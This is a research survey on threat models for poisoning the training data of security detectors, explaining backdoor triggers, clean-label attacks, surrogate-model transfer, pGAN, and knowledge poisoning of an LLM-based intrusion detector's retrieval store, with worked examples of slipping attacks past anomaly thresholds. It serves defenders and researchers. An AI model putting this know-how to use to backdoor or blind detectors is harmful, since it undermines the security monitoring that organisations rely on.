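# Threat models for poisoning the training data of cybersecurity detectors

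## How does a security detector learn, and how can its training data be poisoned?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training samples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Tools that detect malicious files, network intrusions and junk email are obvious targets because they increasingly learn from data, much of which comes from outside the organisation that trains them. Some of it has to come from attackers, because a malware classifier cannot learn to recognise malware without examples of it.

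How dangerous poisoning is depends on the attacker. Security researchers describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in a threat model. An attack may work for someone who can read the whole training set of the detector under attack, called the victim detector, but fail for someone who can only send it an email. Assessing the danger an attacker poses therefore requires knowing how a detector is trained and where an outsider can influence it.

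### From samples to a working detector

A malware classifier labels a file as malicious or benign. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security company typically builds one. The company acquires files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone can submit a file for checking. It needs them because good detection requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is so varied (custom programs, old versions, the output of different compilers) that it is hard to cover otherwise. The platform scans each file with a pool of antivirus engines, and their verdicts become the file's label. The company may add a small set of files vetted by its own staff.

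Software then converts each file into a list of numbers called features. EMBER, a public dataset that researchers use to imitate this process, represents each Windows program with 2,351 features. The training algorithm searches for a rule that uses these features to separate malicious files from benign ones, and the company ships the trained detector to its customers. Because software and malware keep changing, many antivirus companies keep collecting files in the wild and retraining their detectors.

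Outsiders therefore supply both the files and the labels, with the labels coming from other companies' antivirus engines. An attacker can submit files as easily as anyone else but has no direct control over how the engines label them. Each retraining gives the attacker another chance to poison the detector.

Network intrusion detectors watch traffic instead of files. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studied detectors that use logs from Zeek, a widely used monitoring tool that records the start time, duration, ports, packets and bytes of each connection. The detector groups the connections in each 30-second window by internal machine and destination port, then computes counts, sums, minima and maxima. Anyone who can send traffic across the network contributes to those figures. Some detectors of this kind learn from labelled traffic. Others, called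 anomaly detectors, learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. Normal traffic drifts with the time of day and the programs in use, so an anomaly detector needs regular retraining, often on data that nobody has checked.

A language model can also sort alerts or network flows by reading a description of each one and writing a verdict with reasons. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for network flows. It turns a flow into text, looks up the most similar past flows in a store of labelled examples, and gives both to the language model. The system was a weak detector, scoring 0.27 on macro-F1 (a measure averaged over traffic classes, where 1 is perfect), against 0.68 for an ordinary classifier built from decision trees on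 the same balanced test set. Language models also give attackers more places to poison. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they train in several stages, from bulk text through narrower examples to human preferences, and that each stage takes in data an attacker might reach.

### Poisoning, evasion and the document store

Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and alters an input at the time of use, for instance by padding a malicious file until the detector passes it. An evader has to get each new file past the detector, while poisoning takes more work at the outset but may produce a detector that lets through a range of malware.

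Apurba and colleagues use the term knowledge poisoning for tampering with a detector's document store, which is a different attack from poisoning its training data. Their detector searches its store at every query. An attacker who can write to the store adds records of real attacks labelled as benign. When a similar attack arrives, the search returns these records, and the language model receives false evidence that the traffic is harmless. The model's parameters don't change, so deleting the false records removes the problem, whereas a model trained on poisoned data stays poisoned until someone retrains or repairs it. Both attacks can use the same route, since a store may automatically take in records from the kind of outside feed that also supplies training data.

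### What the poisoner wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts data poisoning attacks by their aim. An attacker may want to make the detector wrong so often that people stop using it. This is hard to hide because the usual measures of accuracy fall. An attacker may instead want the detector to misclassify a few chosen targets and otherwise work normally.

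The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is a learned response to a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The detector's behaviour on other inputs stays almost unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger to some training samples so that the detector associates it with the benign class, and later puts the same trigger into malware. This requires access to both the training data and the input at the time of use. Malware authors already have the second, because they can alter their own malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a narrower backdoor that protects only the attacker's own family of malware. The detector may still catch other people's malware even when it carries the trigger, so a defender who tests for a backdoor by putting suspected triggers on assorted malware might miss it.

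These categories overlap a little. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on one simple type of anomaly detector as general degradation, but the attack on such a detector worked through below is meant to get a particular malicious input past it.

### The first attacks, 2006 and 2008

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, described an attack on Polygraph. Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and extracted the byte patterns that all copies of a worm shared, to use as a signature. In the attack, the worm sends a decoy alongside each copy of itself. The decoy resembles the worm except in the few bytes the worm needs to function. Both enter the pool of suspicious traffic, and Polygraph extracts the wrong common pattern. Polygraph's designers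 had reported that it could handle a pool with 80% accidental noise, but 50% deliberate noise stopped it from reliably producing useful signatures.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described a similar attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sent messages full of dictionary words, which the filter learned as spam, so ordinary words then counted against legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A more focused attack used only words likely to appear in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and a well-informed attacker could keep that message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

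Accounts differ on who introduced poisoning attacks. Zhao and colleagues credit Marco Barreno, a co-author of the spam work, and his collaborators. Learning theorists had studied deliberately corrupted training data since the late 1980s, but had not connected it to the kinds of model that security tools later used.

### Labels, and two numbers to read with care

How an attacker can poison the training data depends largely on whether they control the labels. An attacker who does can submit malware marked as benign, and the detector learns the mistake. Attackers can rarely do this when antivirus engines assign the labels, but clean-label poisoning doesn't require control of them. In the attack that Severi and colleagues designed against malware classifiers, the poisoned samples are benign programs that carry the trigger. The engines correctly label them benign, and the detector learns to treat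 the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The spam attack was also clean-label, although it came before the term was common, because its messages were correctly labeled as spam in the training data.

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, which is one reason to look at the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. This rate can make an attack look smaller than it is. At a rate of 2%, the dictionary messages that Nelson and colleagues sent to SpamBayes contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator counting messages would see only a few extra, but checking message size would make the attack obvious.

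The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned detector misclassifies as intended. In one experiment on EMBER, Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 training samples (1%) with a trigger that set 8 of the 2,351 features. The poisoned classifier then recognised on average less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean classifier had caught, a success rate above 97%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1%. The experiment made the generous assumption that the attacker could set any feature at will.

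### A worked example

A simple detector might monitor one number, such as the megabytes a machine sends out each minute, and raise an alarm when that number exceeds the mean of its training data plus 15. If 100 training values average 10, the limit is 25, and the detector catches an attack that sends 26 megabytes in a minute.

Now the attacker sends ten values of 24. None sets off the alarm, so the detector keeps all ten as examples of normal traffic. At the next retraining, the 110 values add up to 1,000 + 240 = 1,240, so the mean rises to 11.27 and the limit to 26.27. The attack at 26 now passes. The poisoning rate is about 9%. Eight values of 24 would have been just enough.

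The poisoned values had to stay within the detector's limit. Values of 40 would have increased the mean faster, but the detector would have raised an alarm and, in this setup, kept them out of its training data. The attacker could therefore only increase the mean a little at a time.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) covers the general case, in which the detector uses many features instead of one number and tests how far a point is from the centre of the training data. The attacker's best move is to place each poisoned point at the limit of what the detector accepts, in the direction of the planned attack. The number of points needed depends on whether the detector discards old data. If it keeps every point, each new one has less effect, and the number of poisoned points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move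 the limit. If it keeps a fixed number of points and drops an old one for each new one, the number needed grows only in proportion to that distance.

Suppose the detector retrains after every value, only the attacker is sending, and each new value in the forgetful detector replaces an average one. With the figures above, raising the limit by 15 takes about 170 poisoned values if the detector never forgets and about 100 if it keeps 100 values in memory. Raising it by 45 takes about 1,900 values if the detector never forgets and about 300 if it does. But a detector that never forgets also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which retraining was meant to track. The attacker also usually isn't alone on the network, and Kloft and Laskov show that a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic can put a strict upper bound on how far the limit moves.

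### Why files and network flows are harder to poison than images

Much of the later work on backdoors started from images, where a small bright patch in the corner of a photograph can serve as a trigger and still leave a valid image. Triggers are harder to add to programs, because a program may not run after a few of its bytes are changed.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, the set of real objects such as programs or PDF files, from the feature space, the set of lists of numbers that the detector works with. A feature mapping φ converts an object z to its features x, so that φ(z) = x. An attacker can often calculate the ideal x, but needs a real object with those features to use it. For software, φ generally has no inverse, because a given x may belong to many programs or to none.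 The attacker therefore edits a real program to try to bring its features close to the ideal x. Edits made only to keep the program valid also change other features, which the paper calls side-effect features.

They also name four conditions for changing the object. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must still work as intended, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning before the detector sees it. They wrote about evasion, but a poisoner who submits real files faces the same conditions. In a backdoor attack, the conditions apply both to the benign files that carry the trigger into training and to the malware that carries it afterwards.

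The experiment on EMBER gives an idea of how much harder poisoning becomes when the attacker can set only some features. Most of the 2,351 features come from a hash function and can't easily be controlled by editing the file, which left Severi and colleagues with 35. Many of those depend on one another (adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections), and removing the interdependent ones left 17. The backdoor still worked with only those 17, though somewhat less well. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made it roughly as effective as a backdoor that could use any feature at 1%. So the constraint made the attack harder but did not rule it out, at least for Windows programs.

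Network traffic is harder to manipulate because one feature list summarises many connections, the attacker can add traffic but not remove or change what is already there, and protocols have to match their usual ports. Severi and colleagues nonetheless report effective backdoors on network flows at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%. Others are less convinced that attacks in this area carry over to real networks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises evasion researchers who altered real packets for not checking whether the traffic still did its harmful work. The same check matters for any poisoning result, because a success rate measured on feature lists alone does not account for the problem-space constraints that real attackers face.

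### The parts of a threat model

Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is one of the aims above, and the attacker usually also wants to stay unnoticed. A poisoner's capabilities include how many samples they can add and whether they can alter existing samples, control labels, change inputs at the time of use, or query the detector and see its answers. Someone who can rewrite the model's parameters or source code has gone beyond data poisoning. Knowledge ranges from white-box (full) through grey-box (partial) to black-box (little or none). An attacker who makes false samples with a generative model also has some level of access to that model.

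In the worked example, the attacker's goal is to get a value of 26 past the alarm. The attacker's capability is to add values that the detector accepts, without deleting any or changing the limit directly. The attacker's knowledge is that the limit is 25. This helps a lot, because an attacker who did not know the limit and kept to values of 15 to be safe would need to add 25 of them instead of eight.

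## What does an attacker know about the detector at each level of access?

An attacker could know far more about a real detector than the single limit in the worked example. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much of this they know.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's design, any defences and the hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the detector works or the data it was trained on, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs.

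Grey-box access covers everything between white-box and black-box access. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. Another common assumption is that the attacker knows the features and has data that resembles the training data. Knowing the features matters more in security than in image recognition, where the features are usually the pixels.

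Researchers do not use these labels consistently. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features, collects similar data and cannot query the detector, which fits the grey-box definition of Vassilev and colleagues. In the poisoning survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that many attacks known as black-box assume partial knowledge of the data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues class the 2008 spam attack as white-box, although its dictionary version needed little more than an understanding of how the filter scored words. Comparing two "black-box" results therefore requires checking what knowledge and access each attacker had.

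### Knowledge and capability

Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. Capabilities include control of training data, control of labels and query access to the detector. An attacker can have one without the other. A former engineer might remember every feature and hold a copy of the training set, yet have no way to insert a sample. A stranger who uploads thousands of files to a threat-intelligence platform may get many of them into a training set without knowing which company uses it.

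*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an attacker's capability can matter when knowledge stays the same. One experiment attacked a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, using signs such as misconfigured servers and blacklisted addresses. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded in 63% of attempts in one scenario, but in only 5% when they could influence fewer of the features. Both count as white-box attackers, so that label alone is a poor guide to the danger.

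Query access is a capability, but an attacker can also use it to gain knowledge. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case from 2016, when Bin Liang and colleagues studied the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The filter ran inside the browser, so anyone could test as many web pages on it as they liked. The researchers started as black-box attackers, with no inside knowledge, and worked out the type of algorithm, its parameters and its most important features, which gave them close to white-box knowledge.

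### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An evader can study the detector as it stands. A poisoner has to predict a detector that does not exist yet, because training on the poisoned data will change it. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with one level inside another. In a form adapted from Demontis and colleagues, the attacker's level is:

maximise A(φ(V), w(P)) over the permitted poison sets P

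and the detector's level is:

w(P) = the value of w that minimises L(φ(D ∪ P), w)

P is the poison set, D is the clean training data, and D ∪ P is the two combined. As before, φ is the feature mapping. The detector's parameters are w, and the training loss L measures how badly a detector with those parameters fits its training data. The detector's level is ordinary training, in which the company, unaware that some of the data is poisoned, looks for the parameters with the lowest loss and ends up with w(P).

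V is the set of samples the attacker uses to evaluate the poisoned detector, and A is the attacker's objective, a score for how well the detector serves the attacker on V. For an attacker who wants to make the detector useless, V could be ordinary files and A the detector's error on them. For a backdoor, V would include malware carrying the trigger, and A would rise as the detector classified more of that malware as benign. "Permitted" refers to the limits of the attacker's capability. Usually, P can make up only a small share of the training set, and the attacker must be able to make every sample in P.

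The detector from the worked example, with its limit at the mean plus 15, fits this form. Its only parameter, w, is the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances to the training data. The attacker wants to raise the mean from 10 to at least 11, so that a value of 26 passes. With 100 clean values and k poisoned values of 24, w(P) = (1,000 + 24k) / (100 + k), which first exceeds 11 at k = 8. If the detector had learned from 1,000 clean values with the same mean, the attacker would need 77 poisoned values. An attacker who knew the mean but underestimated the size of the training set could therefore add too few.

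With larger models, an attacker typically starts from some poisoned sample x and improves it in small steps. Each step requires an estimate of how a small change in x would alter the retrained parameters, and how that would alter A. Demontis and colleagues derive the estimate by the chain rule:

dA/dx = −M H⁻¹ (dA/dw)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and M holds its mixed derivatives with respect to x and the parameters. In effect, H measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. In the worked example with ten poisoned values, raising one of them by 1 raises the mean by only 1/110, because it is averaged with 109 other values. The attacker cannot calculate H exactly without the whole training set. The method also needs a loss that changes smoothly. Decision trees and random forests do not have one,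 so attacks on them need a different strategy or a smooth substitute.

At the lower levels of access, terms of the problem go missing:

| Term | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, the clean training data | Known | Perhaps a part of it, or similar data | Unknown |
| φ, the features | Known | Often known, at least in part | A guess |
| L and the training algorithm | Known | Sometimes known | A guess |
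| w(P), the parameters after poisoning | Predictable | An estimate | A rough estimate at best |

V does not fit neatly into any of these columns, and Cinà and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of knowledge. They point out that an attack designed around particular samples should not be expected to work on others. Malware authors have their own malware, but they may not yet have the version they will release after the detector retrains.

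If the company retrains from scratch, the detector's current parameters do not appear in the poisoner's problem. An attacker who knows the data, features and algorithm can reproduce them, apart from any randomness in training, but an attacker who has only the parameters must still guess how the next round of training will change them. Stolen parameters therefore help an evader more than they help a poisoner, unless the company updates its existing model.

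### Surrogate models and when their results transfer

An attacker who lacks the real data or algorithm can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim detector, using a substitute dataset that ideally comes from the same source as the real one. The attacker then solves the two-level problem for the surrogate. The attack transfers if the resulting poison also works on the real detector.

Cinà and colleagues report that most black-box poisoning attacks use surrogates instead of queries. A likely reason is that queries give a poisoner slow feedback. An evader sees at once whether a changed file passes, but a poisoner has to wait for the detector to retrain.

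A small error in the surrogate can make the attack fail. Suppose the attacker of the simple detector collects 100 values of similar traffic, and they average 10.5 instead of 10. The surrogate's limit is then 25.5, while the real limit is 25. On the surrogate, four poisoned values of 25.5 are enough to let 26 through, so the attacker sends four. The real detector raises an alarm for each one and keeps them out of its training data, so its limit does not change.

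Demontis and colleagues found that an attack is more likely to transfer when the surrogate's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the real detector's. Let g be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the real detector, which points in the direction where a small change to the poisoned sample helps most, and let ĝ be the corresponding gradient on the surrogate. A white-box attacker who makes a change of size ε along g gains about ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. An attacker who makes a change of the same size along ĝ gains about ε‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and ĝ. This is about half the white-box gain when the directions are 60 degrees apart, and about zero when they are at right angles.

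The formula separates the detector's vulnerability from the attacker's lack of knowledge about it. The length of g depends only on the real detector, while the angle depends on how closely the surrogate imitates it. Regularisation, which penalises complicated rules during training, tends to make g shorter, so a defender can limit the damage without knowing anything about the surrogate.

They also found that attacks transfer poorly from a surrogate whose loss changes a lot when it is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. An attack on such a model may exploit a quirk that the real detector lacks. Simpler models vary less, so they often make better surrogates, even when the target is complex.

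Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, and report that the experiments supported them. But the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, and their poisoning attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy rather than plant backdoors. They also assumed throughout that the attacker knew the features.

### FAIL: what partial knowledge was worth

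Suciu and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions: the features the attacker knows about, the learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the poison (which may differ from the victim's), the labelled training instances available to the attacker, and leverage, which is the set of features the attacker can change. The first three mostly concern knowledge, and leverage is a capability.

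The model includes questions for experiment designers. Which features could the defender keep secret? Is the class of algorithm public? Does the attacker have enough samples to train a good classifier? Which features can the attacker modify, and what else changes as a result?

They applied it to their own clean-label attack, StingRay, which tries to get one chosen malicious app past a detector. Each poisoned sample is a benign app with a few of the malicious app's features added. The victim was a reimplementation of Drebin, an Android malware detector with 545,333 features, and the poison could make up at most 0.5% of its training set. They ran 1,717 attempts under each set of assumptions. The attacker first tested the poison on a surrogate, so there are two success rates, one that the attacker saw on the surrogate and one on the real detector.

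| What the attacker had | Success on the surrogate | Success on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| A different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The right algorithm with the wrong settings | 38% | 35% |
| A tenth of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| The same number of other apps of the same kind | 53% | 21% |
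| Full knowledge, but control of only about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Not knowing all the detector's features weakened the attack by far the most. An attacker who knew 60% of the features did worse than one who knew all of them but had none of the real training data. The attacker would also have had no warning of this. With 20% of the features, an attacker relying on the surrogate would have expected nearly four in five attempts to work, but only about one in 33 did.

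Keeping the algorithm or the training data secret protected the detector much less. An attacker with a tenth of the real training data did only slightly better than one with the same number of similar apps. With about 44,000 similar apps, the attacker succeeded 29% of the time, roughly as often as with 8,514 apps from the real training data.

These results fit with those of Demontis and colleagues. Surrogates can work well when the attacker knows the features but can fail badly otherwise. Security companies already tend to keep features secret instead of algorithms, and this evidence supports that choice.

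The pattern did not hold for images. On a classifier of everyday objects, an attacker who could not see the outer 66% of each picture succeeded 71% of the time, against 70% with full knowledge. The edges of a picture may contain little information about the object in it, which would explain why hiding them did not reduce the attacker's success. An attacker's success therefore depends on which features are secret as well as how many. Attackers who could alter only three-quarters of each image succeeded 78% of the time, because smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. This is a problem for any scheme that simply ranks attackers from weak to strong, because attackers with more power do not always succeed more often.

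### Attacker power over a network intrusion detector

FAIL describes what an attacker has, but not how likely anyone is to have it. Apruzzese and colleagues examine that likelihood for network intrusion detectors. They assume an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay hidden, and they consider five kinds of power the intruder might have over the detector.

An attacker may have read access to the training data, write access or neither. An attacker who can read the data can train a similar detector, but poisoning requires write access. Neither kind of access guarantees that the attacker knows which features the detector uses. An attacker can add traffic without knowing what the detector measures, and the stored training data may be raw packets from which the detector later calculates its features. If the organisation runs its own detector, the data should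 be on a well-protected machine. If it buys the detector, the attacker would have to break into the vendor's systems, which is harder but could affect every customer.

They think most attackers will have partial knowledge of the feature set. Intrusion detectors all analyse network traffic, so an expert can guess that the features include measures such as the length of a connection. Attackers are much less likely to know the trained model. An intruder who could modify it would already control the defence and would not need a method as subtle as poisoning.

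The fourth kind of power is an "oracle", meaning feedback from the detector. The intruder can easily send traffic, but alerts go to the security staff, not the intruder, and strange traffic may set off other defences. Feedback is easier to get if the detector automatically blocks what it flags, because the intruder can see which connections get through. A well-funded attacker might also buy the same commercial product and test it in private, although the target may have configured its copy differently.

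The fifth is the depth of manipulation, meaning whether the attacker works in the problem space or the feature space. Working in the feature space means setting feature values directly, which would require control of the software that calculates them.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data, and so can evade the detector but not poison it. A poisoning attack that Pan Li and colleagues published in 2018 cut the accuracy of intrusion detectors from over 95% to nearly 50%. That attack assumed that the attacker knew every feature and could read the entire training set and add to it, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider unrealistic.

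They are less convincing on detectors that retrain on live traffic. They accept that an intruder can then add samples indirectly, but call the strategy unfeasible without read access, because the intruder cannot be sure that the samples enter the training set. That seems too strong, since in the worked example, values of 24 raise the mean even if the attacker can't check that the detector kept them. Uncertainty makes poisoning less reliable and probably means it takes more effort, but doesn't make it impossible. Their conclusion also applies poorly to malware classifiers, whose makers depend on files that anyone can submit.

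### Three hard cases

Suppose a company publishes its detector's features but keeps the weights, the parameters it learned, secret. Vassilev and colleagues would call an attacker with this information grey-box, while Demontis and colleagues would call the same attacker black-box. How well this attacker can poison the detector depends mostly on access to the training data. If the data and the algorithm are also public, the attacker can train a near-copy of the detector, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection. The copy may still not be exact. In the image experiment by Suciu and colleagues, even the attacker with full knowledge measured 78% success in advance but achieved 70%, because the training software processed samples in a varying order. If the training data is private, the attacker needs a surrogate and faces all the problems of transferring an attack from it to the detector.

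An attacker with a tenth of the training set has grey-box knowledge according to Zhao and colleagues, who give a subset of the training data as an example, but so does an attacker with nine-tenths. The scheme from Apruzzese and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two either, since it records only whether the attacker can read the data. FAIL does record the amount, and on Drebin a tenth gave a 27% success rate. But Suciu and colleagues also found signs that the poison relied on particular clean samples being in the victim's training set, so a tenth that contained those samples could help the attacker more than a larger share without them.

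The hardest case to classify is an attacker who can query the service that labels the training data but not the detector, because researchers define "oracle" differently. VirusTotal, an antivirus scanning service, labelled the apps in Drebin's dataset. Suciu and colleagues call such a service an oracle. Apruzzese and colleagues use the term only when the answers come from the detector, so by their definition this attacker has no oracle.

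Access to the labels still helps an attacker check whether a poisoned sample is likely to enter the training set as benign, and it can provide labels for a surrogate's training data. The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the attack remains clean-label, and doesn't learn anything about the detector's features. Suciu and colleagues made thousands of modified apps to see what labels VirusTotal would assign. Of the 11,847 based on apps that the service still considered benign, 89% kept a benign label. Their simulated attacker released every sample without using this feedback, so an attacker who checked first could presumably waste fewer. The best description of an attacker with label access is grey-box with no query access to the detector, plus a sentence about the labelling service.

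### Is "grey-box" too broad, and is "white-box" too strong?

Suciu and colleagues argue that the usual categories are too rigid for real products. A commercial malware detector may combine a published architecture with private data from customers' machines. Some of its features may be easy to guess, such as the system calls a program makes, while others are secret, such as a file's reputation score. An attacker could know a lot about one part and nothing about another. In their Drebin experiment, attackers who all count as grey-box succeeded between 3% and 35% of the time, so a defender learns almost nothing from the label alone. It would be more useful to report separately what the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the data, and then what the attacker can do.

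White-box access is clearly defined, but few real attackers have it. Apruzzese and colleagues worry that unrealistic threat models lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems or to conclude that no machine-learning detector can be trusted.

Assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the detector lets researchers test a defence without relying on secrecy. Vassilev and colleagues, Cinà and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues all defend this assumption as a worst case. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences against evasion that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team defeated with attacks designed for them. A secret can also leak, or an attacker may piece it together from public information, and a defence that depends on it would then stop working without anyone noticing.

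So a white-box test is useful for judging a defence, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attacks will succeed. It also may not show the worst case, because it measures only one attack method under one set of capabilities. For example, StingRay did better on images when the attacker could change less of each picture, so its white-box result on images was not the worst case.

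## What does access to a generative model add?

The attacker in the worked example could type the poisoned values by hand, but poisoning a larger detector can take thousands of samples. A generative model, which learns from a set of examples and produces new ones like them, can make that many.

How much access to a generative model helps an attacker depends partly on whose model it is. An attacker may use their own generator, which the defender never sees, to make poisoned data. An attacker may also try to corrupt a generator that the defender uses to make synthetic training data for a detector, in which case the generator is part of the system under attack. "Access to the generator" can refer to either situation.

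### Levels of access to each kind of generator

*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes the main types of generative model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One makes samples, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether a sample is real. A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the ones before it. Older statistical models such as Bayesian networks can also generate data. Every type has to make assumptions, because many distributions fit the same examples.

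The three levels of access carry over from detectors to generators, but they mean different things for the two owners:

| Access | The attacker's generator | The defender's generator |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The attacker has the weights, and can retrain the model and change its training objective | The attacker knows the training data, design, settings and weights |
| Grey-box | The attacker can fine-tune the model through a provider's service but can't see the weights or change the objective | The attacker knows some of this, such as the training data but not the design |
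| Black-box | The attacker can only send prompts to a hosted model and read the results | The attacker knows little or nothing, and at most sees some output |

An attacker who makes poisoned data with an open-we weights model, which anyone can download, has white-box access to that model. If a company built its own generator by fine-tuning the same model on private traffic, the attacker has only grey-box access to that generator, because they know the original weights but not the fine-tuned ones. If the company instead makes its synthetic data by prompting a hosted model, an attacker can prompt that model too, but this doesn't normally change the answers the company gets.

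As with detectors, even an attacker with full knowledge of the defender's generator cannot poison it without a way to put samples into its training data.

### pGAN: a generator trained to do damage

White-box access to a generator lets the attacker train it using the detector's responses. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) did this with a system called pGAN in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*. Earlier attacks solved the two-level problem for each poisoned sample, which takes too much computing for large neural networks. A 2017 attack by Chaofei Yang and colleagues had used a generative model to make poison faster, but it gave the attacker no control over how conspicuous the poison was.

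pGAN adds a third network to the usual two. Besides the generator and the discriminator, it has a classifier that stands in for the victim. The three train together on one objective, which the generator's training pushes down and the training of the other two pushes up. In slightly changed notation, it is:

αS + (1 − α)F

S = (average of ln d over real samples) + (average of ln(1 − d) over generated samples)

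F = −[λ × (average loss on generated samples) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on real samples)]

Here d is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real, so S is high when the discriminator separates real samples from generated ones. F is high when the classifier fits its training data well, and λ is the share of that data that comes from the generator. To lower the sum, the generator has to make samples that the discriminator rates as real and that are hard for the classifier to fit.

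The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between stealth and damage. Suppose the generator could produce either of two samples. The discriminator gives the stealthier one a 50% chance of being real, and the classifier's loss on it is 0.2. The more damaging one gets a 10% chance of being real, but its loss is 2. The generator's training favours the sample with the lower value of α ln(1 − d) − (1 − α) × loss, where d is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the sample is real. This formula leaves out the constant λ, as pGAN's training procedure does at this step. At α = 0.9, the stealthier sample scores −0.64 and the more damaging one −0.29, so training favours the stealthier one. At α = 0.1, the scores are −0.25 and −1.81, so training favours the more damaging one. The preference changes at an α of about 0.75.

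At α = 1, pGAN no longer uses the classifier and becomes an ordinary GAN. At α = 0, nothing keeps the poison close to the real data. In a demonstration with points on a plane, the poison at α = 0 did a lot of damage to a simple classifier but lay far from the class whose label it carried. Poison that had to be inconspicuous had very little effect on that classifier.

The main experiments used images. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the poison on handwritten 3s and 5s by filtering outliers from all the training data, then training a new classifier on what was left. At α = 0.1, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12%, but only when 40% of the training data was poisoned. A narrower attack on a classifier of all ten digits needed only 4% of the data to be poisoned to raise the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

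The filter hardly helped. For every α of 0.1 or more, it removed a smaller share of the poison than of the real images. Real data includes odd examples, while pGAN tended to produce typical ones, so a defender who only looks for outliers may throw away good data and keep the poison.

These results are weak evidence of how pGAN would do against a malware classifier, because the attacker knew everything about the victim, could set every feature and could choose the labels. In the experiment with 3s and 5s, the attacker labelled images that looked partly like a 3 as 5s. The equivalent for malware would be a file that looks partly malicious but has a benign label, which is hard to arrange when antivirus engines assign the labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that full knowledge is unrealistic in most cases, and suggest an attacker without it could train pGAN on a surrogate.

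pGAN also optimises a different objective from the attacker's. The generator's training rewards samples that the classifier fits badly, whereas the attacker's objective in the two-level problem concerns how the finished classifier behaves on other samples. This substitution makes pGAN fast, because the attacker doesn't have to calculate how each poisoned sample will change the retrained parameters, but it also means that a generator's success in training doesn't guarantee much damage.

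### A generator that makes poisoned traffic look normal

Severi and colleagues used a generator for a more modest purpose in their study of network-flow classifiers. Their backdoor trigger was a short series of connections that gave chosen features unusual values. The generator filled in the rest of each log entry so that the trigger would blend in with benign traffic, but it did not choose the features or their values.

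The attacker had 15% of one traffic capture, taken from the same university network as the victim's training data, and knew how the detector turned logs into features. To choose the trigger's eight features, the attacker either queried the detector many times or trained a decision tree on the captured traffic. The decision tree worked at least as well on average, so access to the detector's outputs added little for an attacker who already had the features and similar data. With the better of two methods for training the tree, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time against one type of detector at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 95% of the time at 1%.

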